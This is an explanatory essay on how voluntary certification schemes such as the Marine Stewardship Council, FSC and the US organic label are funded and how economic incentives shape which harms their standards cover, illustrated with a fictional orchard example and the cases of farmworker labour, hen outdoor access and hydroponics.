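# How voluntary certification markets decide which harms get measured

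## How voluntary certification works and who pays for it

In voluntary certification, a firm asks an outside body to check its product or practices against a published standard. A firm that passes gets a certificate, and usually the right to show a label that buyers recognise. Examples include organic food, Fair Trade coffee, paper from certified forests, "green" office buildings, and the information-security certificates that software companies show to their clients. *A Review of Eco-labels and their Economic Impact* (Yokessa and Marette, 2019) cites a count of 463 environmental labels in 2018.

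*Standardization, Certification, and Labeling* (Matus, 2010) distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse. The standard is the set of criteria, certification is the process of verifying that something meets them, and the label tells buyers the result. If the standard leaves out a harm, an inspector has no reason to look for it. Because no firm has to apply, the people who write the standard have to consider what firms will accept and what customers will pay for.

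### Why anyone needs a label

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson separated "search" goods, which a buyer can inspect before paying, like a coat, from "experience" goods, which a buyer has to try, like a bottle of wine. Dulleck's *The Economics of Credence Goods* credits Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) with adding credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. Darby and Karni were interested in sellers who both diagnose a problem and sell the cure. A mechanic might say a gearbox needs replacing, replace it and return a working car, but the driver still won't know whether the old one would have lasted.

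The idea also applies to how goods are produced. Matus gives the example of an apple. Shoppers can judge its colour and firmness in the shop and its taste when they eat it, but neither tells them how growing and transporting it affected the environment. A grower who spends money on cleaner methods therefore can't prove it, and buyers who can't tell the difference won't pay extra. George Akerlof argued in 1970, using the example of used cars, that this is how good products disappear from a market. A label that buyers trust is one remedy.

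Pesticide on an apple and pesticide in the stream below the orchard are both invisible in the shop, but only the pesticide on the apple ends up in the buyer. The pesticide in the stream harms outsiders, meaning people who neither buy the product nor pay for the certificate. A label can inform the buyer about both, but outsiders gain only if buyers act on what they learn. The evidence on shoppers is mildly encouraging. In most of the experiments that Yokessa and Marette collected, people would pay more for food with an environmental label. But the premiums are often small, and people overstate them when the money is hypothetical. It's also hard to tell whether people care about the stream or think the apple is healthier. For many products, the labelled version accounts for less than 5% of sales.

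### One certificate, from the standard to the supermarket

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) is a non-profit organisation whose blue label marks wild-caught fish. As the scheme owner, it writes the standard and licenses the label, but it doesn't inspect the boats of fisheries that want it.

A fishery seeking certification can begin with a trial assessment. According to MSC's *Fishery certification guide*, an independent consultant compares the fishery with the standard and reports in confidence, and the MSC doesn't routinely see the result. So a fishery that learns it would fail can drop the idea without outsiders knowing that it was assessed.

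If the fishery goes ahead, it hires a certifier, the firm that audits it against the standard and issues the certificate. The MSC suggests getting several quotes. Fisheries have reported paying certifiers $15,000 to $120,000 for an assessment, which takes 12 to 18 months. None of that money goes to the MSC. The certifier scores the fishery from 0 to 100 on 28 indicators, grouped under three principles. To pass, the fishery needs at least 60 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 under each principle. If an indicator scores between 60 and 79, the fishery has to raise it to 80, typically within five years. The certificate lasts five years, with an audit every year.

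A company that repacks or relabels the fish on its way to the shop needs its own certificate, to show that certified fish hasn't been mixed with other fish, and pays for that audit too. Finally, a brand or retailer signs a licence to print the blue label. Under MSC's current price list, it pays an annual fee of £200 to £4,000, plus a royalty that starts at 0.5% of the wholesale value of what it sells under the label. A brand with £8 million of labelled sales would pay a £4,000 annual fee and a £40,000 royalty. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, recorded an earlier royalty rate of 0.1%, with a rise to 0.5% due in April 2008.

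MSC's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) puts total income at £36.9 million, with 93.2% from logo licensing royalties and 1.9% from donations and legacies. The MSC earns nothing from a fishery that passes its assessment until a brand puts the label on the fish.

The MSC puts 5% of its royalties, along with donations, into a fund for fisheries and research. The fund gave out £1.1 million in 2025-26, according to MSC's *Annual report 2026 summary* (2026). An octopus fishery in Yucatán received a grant in 2022 to prepare for assessment, which it entered in December 2025.

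The applicant chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. An accreditation body therefore checks whether certifiers are competent and impartial, which Parikh, in *Harnessing Consumer Power*, calls a way to "certify the certifiers". Assurance Services International (ASI), based in Bonn, does this for the MSC and several other schemes, and certifiers pay it under its *Fee Schedule* (2012). National accreditation bodies charge certifiers in a similar way. For example, the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies Fee Schedule* (2018) lists fees of S$1,000 for each assessor's day, S$2,000 a year per programme and S$75 for every accredited certificate.

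### The same money by another route

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which runs the best-known label for wood and paper, collects its money from certifiers instead of brands, and each certifier owes it an annual administration fee. For clients that process or trade wood products, FSC bases the fee on their turnover in forest products, including products that aren't certified (*Annual Administration Fee (AAF)*, 2021). A certifier has to pay even if it can't collect from its clients, but in practice the clients pay. When FSC (2025) announced a 5.7% increase from January 2026, it asked certifiers to tell certificate holders and adjust their prices.

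This fee supports nearly everything FSC does, from writing standards to marketing. It brought in $69.9 million of the $81.0 million the group earned in 2024, according to FSC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). Donations came to $49,000. Donors sometimes pay for specific projects. One €200,000 grant, reported in FSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), was for a project on letting fibres from outside forests into certified products.

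The accounts also show that ASI, which oversees FSC's certifiers, is a wholly owned subsidiary of FSC. FSC (2026) cites contracts, performance reviews and outside audits of ASI as safeguards. FSC's members evidently wanted more, because in 2022 they voted for formal rules on the relationship. FSC began drafting those rules in December 2025.

FLOCERT's *Fee system* lists a non-refundable application fee of €597 for Fairtrade certification. Traders then also pay an annual fee.

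In all of these schemes, the firms that make or sell the product provide most of the money. A firm therefore applies only if the label is worth at least as much to it as the cost of complying plus the fee. Matus lists higher prices among the reasons for joining, along with protecting a brand, learning better ways of working, and persuading politicians that regulation is unnecessary.

### Who the customers are

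Retailers often make the decision that matters before a shopper compares products. In Australia, the supermarket chains Coles, Woolworths and Aldi have committed to putting the MSC label on all their canned tuna, and about 70% of the country's canned tuna now carries it, so shoppers who have never thought about fish stocks buy certified tins anyway. The retailer's motive may be to protect its reputation or to avoid being targeted by campaigners. FSC likewise reports that the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's and two footwear brands strengthened their preference for certified rubber, cork or bamboo in 2025.

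Corporate purchasers are in a different position because they use what they buy. A bank that asks its software supplier for a security certificate wants to protect its own data, and would suffer directly if the supplier were careless.

Governments can ask for certificates as buyers or write them into law. In principle, they have more reason than a shopper to care about the people affected downstream, because those people may be voters.

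Insurers care about any harm that leads to a claim, which can include harm to outsiders if they are able to sue. Lenders have similar concerns. The Asian Development Bank made a $50 million "green loan" to an FSC certificate holder in China, and FSC helped the bank understand what certification meant for the bank's risk checks.

Certification is voluntary if producers can choose whether to apply, regardless of who wrote the standard. Most environmental labels belong to private bodies, and Yokessa and Marette cite an estimate that governments owned about one in six in 2012. For US organic food, the federal government sets the criteria and each farmer decides whether to seek the label. Governments can also make private standards compulsory. Boston, for example, decided to require LEED, a private rating system for green buildings, for new commercial projects above 50,000 square feet. Suppliers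 may also feel they have little choice if their largest customer insists on a certificate.

### Coverage, scope and threshold

Suppose a farm has an apple orchard and a dairy herd beside the same river, and houses thirty pickers in a bunkhouse every autumn. The owner applies for a fictional label called River Safe.

The River Safe standard requires an inspector to test the water draining off the land for insecticide and nitrate. The harms that a standard requires someone to check are its coverage. The workers' bunkhouse is damp and overcrowded, but River Safe has no rule about bunkhouses. This is a coverage gap, a harm that the certified activity causes and the standard doesn't check. Another organisation might respond by offering the farmer an add-on label for workers' housing.

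The certificate's scope is the orchard alone, because the owner applied to certify only that. The inspector therefore takes no samples below the cowshed, although slurry from the cows also puts nitrate into the river and nitrate is on the list.

The threshold is how well the farm must do to pass. If the threshold is 40 milligrams of nitrate per litre, averaged over the year, a farm at 39 and a farm at 5 both pass, and their apples get the same sticker. Parikh distinguishes performance standards, which set such a threshold, from systems-based standards, which specify the management arrangements a firm must have but not the results it must achieve. A systems-based River Safe might ask whether the farm has a written nitrate plan and a person in charge of it. Two farms could both pass and release water with very different nitrate levels into the river.

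So the pickers can sleep in the damp and the slurry can run into the river even when the owner is honest and the inspector competent. Standards also drift, meaning that their coverage, scope or threshold changes over time, in either direction. If River Safe adds bunkhouse inspections next year and relaxes the nitrate limit to 50, it will be stricter about housing and looser about nitrate, with no single answer to whether it has become stricter overall.

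Measuring a harm badly is a different problem from not measuring it at all. If an inspector samples the water after a dry fortnight, when little is running off the land, the nitrate reading will be misleadingly low. Matus describes cruder, real cases in which suppliers keep underage workers out of sight on inspection days, and ASI suspended one of FSC's certifiers in December 2024 after finding evidence of "ghost audits". Somebody broke a rule in these cases, and an accreditation body can look for the breach and punish it.

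In the bunkhouse case, the certifier did what the standard required, so an accreditation body that watched the whole inspection would find no breach. Standards cover some other harms only in part. The MSC won't certify a fishery that a court has convicted of forced labour in the past two years, but the 28 indicators that the certifier scores deal with fish stocks, the surrounding ecosystem and the way the fishery is managed. The rule therefore catches forced labour only where a prosecutor has already investigated it.

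Only the scheme owner can add a missing item like the bunkhouse to the list. Accreditation bodies sometimes supply the evidence for a change. FSC commissioned ASI to investigate how FSC certification was affecting indigenous peoples who live in isolation in Peru, and the findings contributed to a new FSC advice note that strengthened the ban on certified forest overlapping with their reserves.

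## When it pays a scheme to add or leave out a harm

The owners of River Safe could add a rule on the pickers' bunkhouse to their standard, but a farm that dislikes the new rule can leave and stop paying its fee. So the decision to add a harm depends partly on what the farms will accept.

Suppose buyers pay a farm something extra for each property that its label covers. The farm applies if:

*total extra paid for the covered properties ≥ total cost of meeting the rules + the fee*

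This is the participation condition, and it doesn't include the harm itself. Insecticide in a river or poverty wages in an orchard affect the farm's decision only if some buyer will pay more to avoid them, or if the farmer cares about them, as some do.

### A hundred apple farms

In a simple example, a label that covers only pesticide is open to 100 farms. It earns each certified farm an extra 50 a year, in any currency, and the fee is 10. Meeting the pesticide rule costs nothing for a farm that hardly sprays and 100 for the worst-placed farm, with the rest spread evenly between them. A farm at least breaks even if the rule costs it 40 or less, so 40 farms join and the scheme owner collects 400 in fees.

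Now suppose the scheme owner considers requiring decent pay for the pickers. This would cost every farm 30, and buyers would pay only 5 more for it. A certified farm would receive 55 and spend 40 on wages and the fee, leaving 15 to cover the pesticide rule. Only 15 farms can meet that rule for 15 or less, so fee income would fall from 400 to 150. A scheme owner that relies on fees therefore leaves out the wage rule. One that relies on royalties, like the MSC, has the same problem, because every farm that leaves reduces labelled sales.

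Even if the scheme owner charged no fee, only 25 of the 40 farms would join under this rule. To keep all 40, it would have to pay each farm 15 to take the certificate.

Every farm will stay in the scheme only if the new rule earns it at least as much as it costs. A wage rule that cost 4 and earned 5 would bring in a forty-first farm. This gives the scheme owner a reason to prefer a weak rule. If buyers would pay the same 5 for a label that requires only a written pay policy, the owner can add wages to the list and gain a member while leaving the pickers roughly where they were.

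### The problem doesn't depend on greed

Suppose instead that the scheme owner doesn't care about money and wants only to reduce harm. With the pesticide rule alone, 40 farms cut their spraying. With both rules, 15 farms cut their spraying and pay their pickers properly. The wage rule therefore gains better pay on 15 farms and loses cleaner water from 25. It reduces harm overall only if

*15 × (wage benefit per farm) > 25 × (pesticide benefit per farm)*

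which means that a farm's wage benefit has to count for more than about 1.67 times its pesticide benefit. A scheme owner who thought the two equally important would leave the pickers out, and by its own lights it would be right.

Even 1.67 is probably too low, because it is based on the assumption that every farm's pesticide cut is equally valuable. The 15 farms that stay are those that could meet the pesticide rule cheaply, in many cases because they already sprayed little. If the benefit of the rule rises in proportion to its cost, the 25 farms that leave account for 86% of the pesticide improvement. To make up for that loss, the wage benefit per farm would have to be about 2.3 times the average pesticide benefit.

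A scheme owner who cares about a harm still has to cover the scheme's costs. Suppose the scheme needs 300 a year to stay open, and the pesticide label brings in 400. With the wage rule added, the most it could bring in is about 156, by charging a fee of 12.5. Adding wages would close the scheme, even if the owner thought wages ten times as important as pesticide. Real schemes can face this constraint. Fischer and Lyon (2016), in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, describe the bodies behind environmental labels as often non-profit and chronically close to bankruptcy.

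Donors could fill the gap, but they have preferences too. Martin's thesis, *Essays on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2017), models non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as charities and campaign groups, that compete for donations by choosing how broad a mission to announce. A broad mission lets an NGO pick the best project that turns up, while a narrow one assures donors that their money will go to the cause they like. In the model, competition leads to too many NGOs, with missions too narrow to do the most good. The thesis finds that an NGO with no rivals chooses the right breadth, but *NGO mission design*, the article he and Anthony Heyes published from this work, finds that even a lone NGO chooses too narrow a mission.

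### A customer who insists

In the orchard example, a supermarket now offers each certified farm 25 more, but only if the label covers wages. A farm that follows both rules receives 80, spends 40 on wages and the fee, and has 40 left for the pesticide rule. So 40 farms join again, the scheme owner collects 400, and the pickers on all 40 farms get better pay. This costs the supermarket 1,000. When the extra payment is exactly 25, the scheme owner earns the same with or without the wage rule. A larger payment makes the rule profitable for the scheme owner.

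The effect of the supermarket's offer depends mostly on the condition attached to it. Suppose the supermarket paid the extra 25 for any certified apple, whether or not the certificate covered wages. The pesticide-only label would then earn 75 and attract 65 farms, while the label with both rules would still attract 40. The scheme owner would lose 25 members by adding the wage rule, the same number as without the supermarket. A buyer who asks for "certified" goods without saying what the certificate should cover gives more business to whatever label already exists.

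It also follows that a harm doesn't need many sympathisers among shoppers. One large customer who insists on it may be enough.

### When labels compete on strictness

Most economists who model labels study how strict a label is on one harm rather than how many harms it covers. The trade-off is much the same, since a tighter limit raises a firm's costs as an extra rule does.

Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, compare a label run by an environmental NGO with one run by an industry's trade association. In their model, many firms sell the same product but differ in their cost per unit of environmental improvement. Buyers pay more for a stricter label, but each step adds less to the price than the one before. Grants, donations or membership dues cover the labelling bodies' costs, so neither needs fees. The NGO wants the largest total improvement, and the trade association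 wants the largest total profit for its industry. Each loses participants when it tightens its standard.

If only one of them offers a label, the NGO sets a stricter standard than the other would, at least for a broad family of cost distributions that includes the uniform and the normal. Fischer and Lyon work through an example with costs spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1 per unit. In the table, total improvement is the standard multiplied by the share of firms that meet it.

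| Labels on the market | Standard | Share of firms certified | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGO only | 9.0 | 16% | 1.40 |
| Industry only | 2.2 | 43% | 0.94 |
| NGO and industry | 9.0 and 1.5 | 8% and 42% | 1.40 |

On its own, the NGO deliberately leaves 84% of firms unlabeled because the few it does label improve so much. When the trade association introduces its label, nearly half of the NGO's firms switch to it. The association also sets a looser standard than it would without a rival, which draws in firms that had no label before. The gains from these firms exactly offset the losses from those that switch.

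That result depends on firms' costs being evenly distributed. In simulations with other distributions, a second label sometimes helped the environment and sometimes hurt it. The industry association loosened its standard every time. The NGO sometimes tightened its standard and sometimes loosened it, and whenever it loosened, the environment was worse off than with the NGO's label alone. Competition did the most damage where firms had similar costs, because the two labels competed for the same firms. Where costs varied widely, a lenient label could certify firms that would never have met the strict standard. The rivalry between forest labels was one of the cases that prompted the work.

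A different model, in *Label Battles* (Poret, 2016), has similarly mixed results. Two NGOs compete, one focused on high standards and the other on market reach. The first lowers its standard, but the overall weighted level of sustainability rises.

A scheme could not avoid the trade-off in the hundred-farm example by putting pesticide in a basic label and wages in a gold one. No farm would choose gold, since it costs every farm 30 and earns 5. In practice, some farms that already pay well would choose it, but that wouldn't raise anybody's wages. Fischer and Lyon's 2016 paper extends their analysis to tiers, still with a single environmental property. In their model, competition between an NGO and an industry association can increase environmental protection when labels are pass/fail, but always produces less than the NGO would achieve alone when labels are tiered.

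### Too many labels, and too strict

Heyes and Martin conclude from their model in *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs* that competition between labels leads to nearly the opposite of a race to the bottom. Martin also sets out the model in his thesis.

In the model, social issues are arranged around a circle, with carbon footprint at one point and child labour at another. Buyers are spread evenly around the same circle, and each gets less satisfaction from a label the further its issue lies from the one they care about most. A product can carry only one label, and each label covers one issue. Anyone can found an NGO and start a label for a fixed cost. Each NGO then sets its standard to maximise the good its label does, which is the benefit per item multiplied by the number of items sold. Buyers understand and trust every label.

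When the number of NGOs is fixed and one label becomes stricter, its products become more expensive and some of its buyers switch to other labels, which gives those labels room to tighten as well. A new label has the opposite effect, because it takes buyers from existing labels, which relax their standards to win them back. Heyes and Martin find that if buyers value good conduct at its true worth to society, there will be too many labels, each too strict. This happens because each NGO counts the good its label does but not the cost to growers and shoppers.

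A standard is "too strict" here if the last bit of improvement costs more than it's worth. Someone who cares only about the river wouldn't object to such a standard. This is why Martin can suggest that lenient industry labels may be helpful, while Fischer and Lyon worry that they'll undo some of an NGO's work. As more labels enter, standards fall towards the level firms would choose if they could prove their good conduct without a label. Martin also finds that NGO standards come closer to the ideal when the buyer gets a private benefit, as people may from organic food, than when the benefit is almost all public, as with dolphin-friendly tuna.

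For the pickers, though, the arrangement of the circle matters more than the result. Since buyers are evenly spaced, every issue has equal support, and equal effort on any issue does equal good. The model therefore leaves out serious harms that hardly any buyer cares about. Martin's tea example also shows that having many labels doesn't ensure broad coverage. PG Tips carried the Rainforest Alliance label, which deals with environmental impact, and the Co-operative's tea carried Fairtrade's, which deals with how the supply chain shares out the profit, so neither label covered the other's main subject.

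In that model, each label covers one issue by assumption. In *Inefficient NGO labels*, Heyes and Martin (2018) also let NGOs choose how broad a label is. Their example of a narrow label is the Smithsonian's for bird-friendly products, and their example of a broad one is the Wildlife Friendly Enterprise Network's, which covers birds and other animals. They find that an established NGO may narrow its label to keep rivals out, and that this leaves society worse off. Letting the rivals in doesn't produce the right set of labels either.

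The example of the hundred farms suggests one reason a broad label is vulnerable to a narrower rival. Suppose the scheme owner has added the wage rule and kept its 15 farms. A newcomer then offers a pesticide-only label at the same fee, and buyers trust it equally. Each of the 15 farms would gain 25 by switching. An owner who expects this may decide to leave wages out from the start. The possibility of a rival can therefore shorten the list of harms a label covers, even though an outsider would see only a single narrow label and no competition.

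### A certifier that wants the revenue

None of these NGOs is trying to make money. *Honest versus Misleading Certification* (Mahenc, 2015) models a certifier that charges firms a fee and weighs its own revenue against the welfare of society. The certifier knows whether a food is organic, while shoppers try to work it out from the label and the price.

Suppose shoppers would pay up to 3 for food they believe is organic, but the food is conventional. A certifier interested only in revenue would earn 1.125 by labelling it truthfully. The certifier could earn 2 by labelling the food organic if shoppers believed the label, because more of them would buy and more firms would pay the fee. Shoppers who see this incentive have no reason to believe the label. Mahenc finds that certification can be honest only if the certifier gives more weight to social welfare than to revenue.

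That result is about lying under a fixed standard, so it doesn't explain which harms the standard will list. Schemes face a related temptation to shorten the list, because a shorter list lets in more products, as a false label does, but an accreditation body can punish only the false label.

Earlier work on profit-seeking certifiers, particularly Alessandro Lizzeri's in 1999, predicted low standards and high fees. Fischer and Lyon think this describes environmental labels poorly, because most of the organizations that run them have little money. They are probably right that profit isn't the motive, but a scheme owner that badly needs 300 a year will watch its fee income about as closely as one that wants the money as profit.

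It's hard to say how well any of these models describes actual schemes. Fischer and Lyon regard theirs as testable, but a test would need a large database of labels and estimates of firms' costs and of what each label changed. Customers may also be only part of the explanation. Taylor (2025), in *Foundations and Fault Lines*, lists among the neglected questions why some certification bodies choose narrow measures that are easy to count while others choose broad ones that are harder to count. His theory puts more weight on the founders. Founders with technical skills and founders with a gift for storytelling can design different certificates for the same market. Their designs also depend on whether buyers' uncertainty is concrete or abstract, and on whether outside pressure groups agree about what they want.

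### What buyers will pay for

The wage rule failed in the orchards because buyers would pay only 5 for it. Real shoppers may be willing to pay more. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled more than 80 published and unpublished papers on what people will pay for socially responsible products in many product categories. It compared products that benefit people, animals or the environment. On average, people were willing to pay 16.8% more for the responsible product, and 60% would pay at least some extra. Both figures were higher for products that benefited people, for example through better working conditions, than for those that benefited the environment.

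On these figures, a scheme owner choosing a single harm to cover might do better with low wages than with damage to the river. This casts doubt on the idea that labels leave out workers because shoppers don't care about them.

But River Safe already covers the river, so its owners need to know how much more people would pay for an apple that is good for the river *and* the pickers than for one that is good only for the river. The 16.8% is the premium for a responsible product, and a second benefit may add much less to the price than the first. Fischer and Lyon make a similar assumption in their model, where each step up in quality adds less to the price. Martin uses the economists' term "warm glow" for the pleasure people take in having bought the right thing, and a shopper may get most of that pleasure from the first sticker.

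The orchard also receives only part of what the shopper pays. On a £2 bag of apples, a 16.8% premium is about 34p, and the shop and the packer can each keep some of it. The 34p may also be too high, since Yokessa and Marette warned that people overstate what they would pay when the money is hypothetical. Experiments in working shops, such as one with Fair Trade coffee, avoid this problem because customers spend their own money.

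Even generous shoppers can reward a wage rule only if they know about it. Bonroy and Constantatos (2014), in *On the Economics of Labels*, describe a common type of label that combines several properties into one score and gives a seal to every product above a set level. The seal looks the same whether or not the score includes wages, so a scheme owner who adds them to the score has to spend money telling shoppers or accept that the rule will earn next to nothing.

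An add-on label for wages would make its subject clear, but it would also be one more label on the apple. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2010) model buyers who aren't sure what standard a label stands for, and find that even a little uncertainty can reduce or eliminate the label's value to the firms that carry it. More labels make the confusion worse, so buyers learn less from each one. Buyers are also most suspicious of a label on a product with a bad reputation. The farms that had treated their pickers worst would therefore benefit least from a wage label, even if they had really improved.

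## Organic food and the harms its label leaves out

The US organic label is the closest real counterpart to the pesticide-only label in the orchard example. Its rules specify in detail what a farmer may spray on a field or feed to a hen, but they don't cover what the farmer pays workers. But the homesteaders and commune dwellers who took up organic farming in the 1960s saw it as an alternative to the whole of industrial agriculture, including its treatment of labour, according to Type Investigations' *Hard Labor* (2006). Tim Mueller, a Californian grower who started with five acres around 1991, told the reporter that organic farming had once been about land reform and labour reform, but that this had been "legislated away, economized away".

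Mueller gave two explanations at once, one about government and one about money. For some of the label's gaps, it's possible to tell which matters more.

### From a movement to a list of permitted inputs

The Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 replaced differing state and private standards with a national one. Its stated purposes are to set national standards for marketing organic products, to assure consumers that those products meet a consistent standard, and to ease interstate trade. Goldie Caughlan, who represented consumers on the federal organic standards board, told Woodworth for *Organic harvest* (2005) that the government regards organic as a marketing programme. She doubted that Congress would have passed the Act with workers' rights in it.

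The Act made the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) both the scheme owner and the accreditation body. It also set up a fifteen-member National Organic Standards Board of farmers, food companies, environmentalists, consumer advocates and others. Organic farmers may use natural substances unless a federal list forbids them, and synthetic ones only if the list allows them. The board's strongest power is over this list, because USDA can't allow a synthetic that the board hasn't recommended. On most other questions the board can only advise.

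USDA published its first draft of the detailed rules in December 1997. The draft left open the possibility of allowing irradiated food, sewage sludge as fertiliser and genetically engineered crops. The public sent in 275,603 comments, most of them hostile, and USDA agreed to exclude all three. It issued a second draft in 2000 and a final rule that December. The rule took full effect in October 2002.

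Some critics think this victory kept the movement from achieving its other goals. A mass campaign needs a demand short enough for a postcard, such as "no sewage sludge". Sludge, radiation and altered genes also affect the food itself, so shoppers could object to them for their own sake. And because the first draft was so much weaker than what organic farmers were already doing, removing its three worst features felt like winning, even though the new version had nothing on labour and only general phrases on outdoor access for animals.

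The argument fits animals better than workers, because the board seems to have dropped labour before the draft appeared. Its founding chair, Michael Sligh, brought a labour organiser to one meeting. Fred Kirschenmann, a grain farmer who served on the board, told Type Investigations that members nearly agreed to require organic farms to give employees health benefits. Then a California farmer who liked the idea pointed out that he couldn't afford health insurance for his own family, and the proposal lapsed.

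The final rule also bars certifiers from making the use of their seals conditional on any practice beyond the federal requirements. States can adopt stricter rules, but only with USDA's approval. There was a decent reason for this, since a national standard was meant to make a carton of organic milk mean the same thing in Maine and Oregon. But in the orchard example, one supermarket helped the pickers by paying extra for a label that covered wages. An organic certifier can't accept that offer by adding wages to what "organic" requires, so the supermarket has to persuade USDA or Congress to change the standard, or find a second label.

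### The people who pull the weeds

Organic rules on inputs spare farmworkers most synthetic pesticides, which can cause anything from headaches to a higher risk of cancer. But Don Villarejo, who ran a large clinical study of Californian farmworkers, told Type Investigations that pesticides accounted for only 1.5% of the major workers' compensation claims between 1990 and 1999, while strain injuries accounted for almost half. Claims probably undercount pesticide harm, since a cancer that appears twenty years later rarely becomes a claim, but the gap is very wide.

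Organic methods can make the physical strain on farmworkers worse. A manager at Grimmway, the world's largest carrot grower, said that one worker can spray the weeds on a conventional field for $30 an acre, while a hand-weeding crew on an organic field can cost up to $1,000 an acre. When farmworker groups asked California's workplace safety agency in 2004 to restrict hand-weeding, organic farmers led the opposition and won an exemption. The label therefore rewards farms for removing one hazard to workers by a method that can add to a more common one, and the standard doesn't require anyone to check the result.

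Three University of California researchers, Aimee Shreck, Christy Getz and Gail Feenstra, asked organic growers whether certification should cover labour. They mailed questionnaires to a random sample of 500 growers in the state, and 188 replied. They also interviewed growers, farmworkers and others in the organic community. Of the growers who replied to the questionnaire, 74% farmed 50 acres or less and 64% sold less than $50,000 a year, according to Grist. Two-thirds hired workers for at least part of the year.

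More than half of survey respondents opposed adding social criteria to the organic standard, Good Fruit Grower reported. Most thought compulsory health insurance or living wages would be unaffordable at current prices. About 40% strongly disagreed with a requirement to respect workers' right to bargain collectively, although California law had guaranteed that right since 1975.

Grist took this last answer as opposition to unions. Some of it surely was, but the question was about certification, and a grower can accept a law without wanting an organic inspector to check compliance. Woodworth reported that the growers agreed in principle that workers should have fair conditions but doubted that organic certification was the way to secure them. Cost doesn't explain the answer well, because a farm that already obeys the law would pay little beyond the cost of proving it.

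The survey also counts farms rather than workers, so a grower with ten acres and two seasonal pickers has the same weight as a company with a packing plant. The results are therefore a poor guide to what large employers think or can afford, but a better guide to which farms a wage rule would drive out of business. Mueller, whose farm had grown to 250 acres by 2006, expected to lose 2% in a bad year and clear 4% in a very good one.

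Customers weren't offering to pay much of the difference. Laurie Demeritt, who ran the market research firm Hartman Group, told Type Investigations that newer organic shoppers cared mainly about their families' health and ranked workers very low, if at all. An older "hard core" cared more. One such shopper in Berkeley said she bought organic partly because it was better for the workers, who she imagined fell ill less often. A wage rule would bring in little extra money from either group, since newer shoppers care little about workers and committed ones think they already pay for better conditions.

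### Hens on porches

The organic rules have always required year-round outdoor access for animals. Some certifiers decided that a raised, screened henhouse porch counted as outdoor access, while others insisted on soil and plants. An egg company can choose its certifier, and one commenter complained to USDA of "certifier shopping". Although the federal rule stops certifiers from competing by being stricter, vague wording still let them attract companies by being more lenient.

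In January 2017, at the end of the Obama administration, USDA published a rule with detailed requirements for animals' living conditions. The Trump administration delayed it three times and withdrew it in 2018.

USDA withdrew the rule mainly on legal grounds. The 1990 Act allows extra standards for the "care" of organic livestock. In the Federal Register (2018), USDA argued that "care" covers only matters like the Act's own examples: antibiotics, synthetic parasite treatments and unnecessary medication. These are all substances, so on this reading a hen's living space fell outside the Act. USDA cited dictionary definitions of "organic" in support, and added that its revised cost and benefit estimates justified withdrawal anyway. Of roughly 72,000 comments, over 63,000 opposed the withdrawal, including some 56,000 form letters, and about fifty supported it.

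The Organic Trade Association, which represents organic businesses, had already sued to bring the rule into force. In March 2020 the judge, Rosemary Collyer, gave USDA 180 days to fix its economic analysis, which the department had conceded was flawed. She called the affair "the administrative process at its never-ending worst", according to the Organic Trade Association's *In Brief*. The Biden administration interpreted the same Act the opposite way. Its replacement rule, finalised in November 2023, sets indoor and outdoor space requirements for poultry, and porches no longer count as outdoor space.

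USDA now justified the rule mainly by what buyers believed. It estimated that people who wrongly thought the hens could get to soil or pasture bought at least 31.5% of organic eggs. In *National Organic Program (NOP); Organic Livestock and Poultry Standards*, USDA estimated that compliance would cost 6 cents a dozen and that shoppers valued outdoor access at about 20 cents on average.

Much of the 20 cents may never reach farms as new income, even though the rule appears to pay for itself. Shoppers who believe that organic hens have pasture are already paying for it, and they won't pay more when it becomes true. Farms with porches would face a new cost, and USDA expected some of them to move to the cage-free market, which would leave farms that already kept hens on grass with fewer low-priced competitors.

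This makes it less surprising that certified firms have lobbied to keep the rule. In April 2026, companies including Perdue Farms, Whole Foods and several egg brands joined the trade association in asking USDA not to rescind it. Their letter, the Organic Trade Association's *Retaining animal welfare as a critical component of the National Organic Standards* (2026), argues that shoppers who stopped trusting the seal on eggs would also trust it less on milk and beef. Distrust didn't spread this way in the orchard example because each farm's premium depended only on the properties the label covered.

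The pressure to cut the rule back comes largely from the National Chicken Council, a trade body for chicken producers, which wants fewer exits, no indoor limit on crowding and permission to keep birds inside below 40°F instead of 32°F. According to Agri-Pulse's *Organic sector pushes USDA to keep animal welfare rule intact*, the council objects because of disease risk, cost and the rule's reach beyond the substances that "traditional" organic requirements cover. USDA said its review was still open. National Chicken Council's *OIRA Releases 2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda* (2026), a July list of planned federal rules affecting chicken, doesn't mention a repeal. In August, Vermont's organic farmers' association, NOFA-VT, still saw a "credible risk" of repeal, according to its *Write to USDA in Support of the Organic Livestock and Poultry Standards* (2026).

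The trade association cites 17% growth in the number of certified organic egg operations between 2023 and 2025 as evidence that the rule isn't deterring farms. But poultry farms that were already certified have until 2029 to meet the outdoor space requirements, so most of the cost is still to come.

### Whether organic needs soil

Early organic farmers thought of their work as feeding the soil, and the 1990 Act requires a crop farm's organic plan to foster soil fertility. Hydroponic growers raise tomatoes or berries without soil, in water or in containers of a material such as coconut fibre, and deliver the nutrients as a liquid. If the nutrients come from permitted sources, the grower can satisfy every rule about inputs.

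In 2010 the standards board recommended that USDA bar hydroponic crops from organic certification. USDA didn't act, and some certifiers approved hydroponic farms while others refused. In November 2017 the board voted again, and a motion to ban hydroponics failed with seven of fifteen votes. USDA confirmed soon afterwards that hydroponic farms could be certified. The campaign group Center for Food Safety and several soil-based growers sued, but lost in federal district court in 2021 and on appeal in 2022. The courts accepted USDA's view that the soil provision applies only to farms that use soil.

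Growing tomatoes in coconut fibre in a greenhouse doesn't erode fields and may use less water than growing them in soil, so this isn't quite the same kind of coverage gap as the bunkhouse. Critics complain that organic prices used to pay farmers to build up soil, and that those farmers now compete with growers who don't have that expense. A shopper who buys organic to avoid pesticide residues has little reason to care whether the tomatoes were grown in soil.

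### Looser in some places, tighter in others

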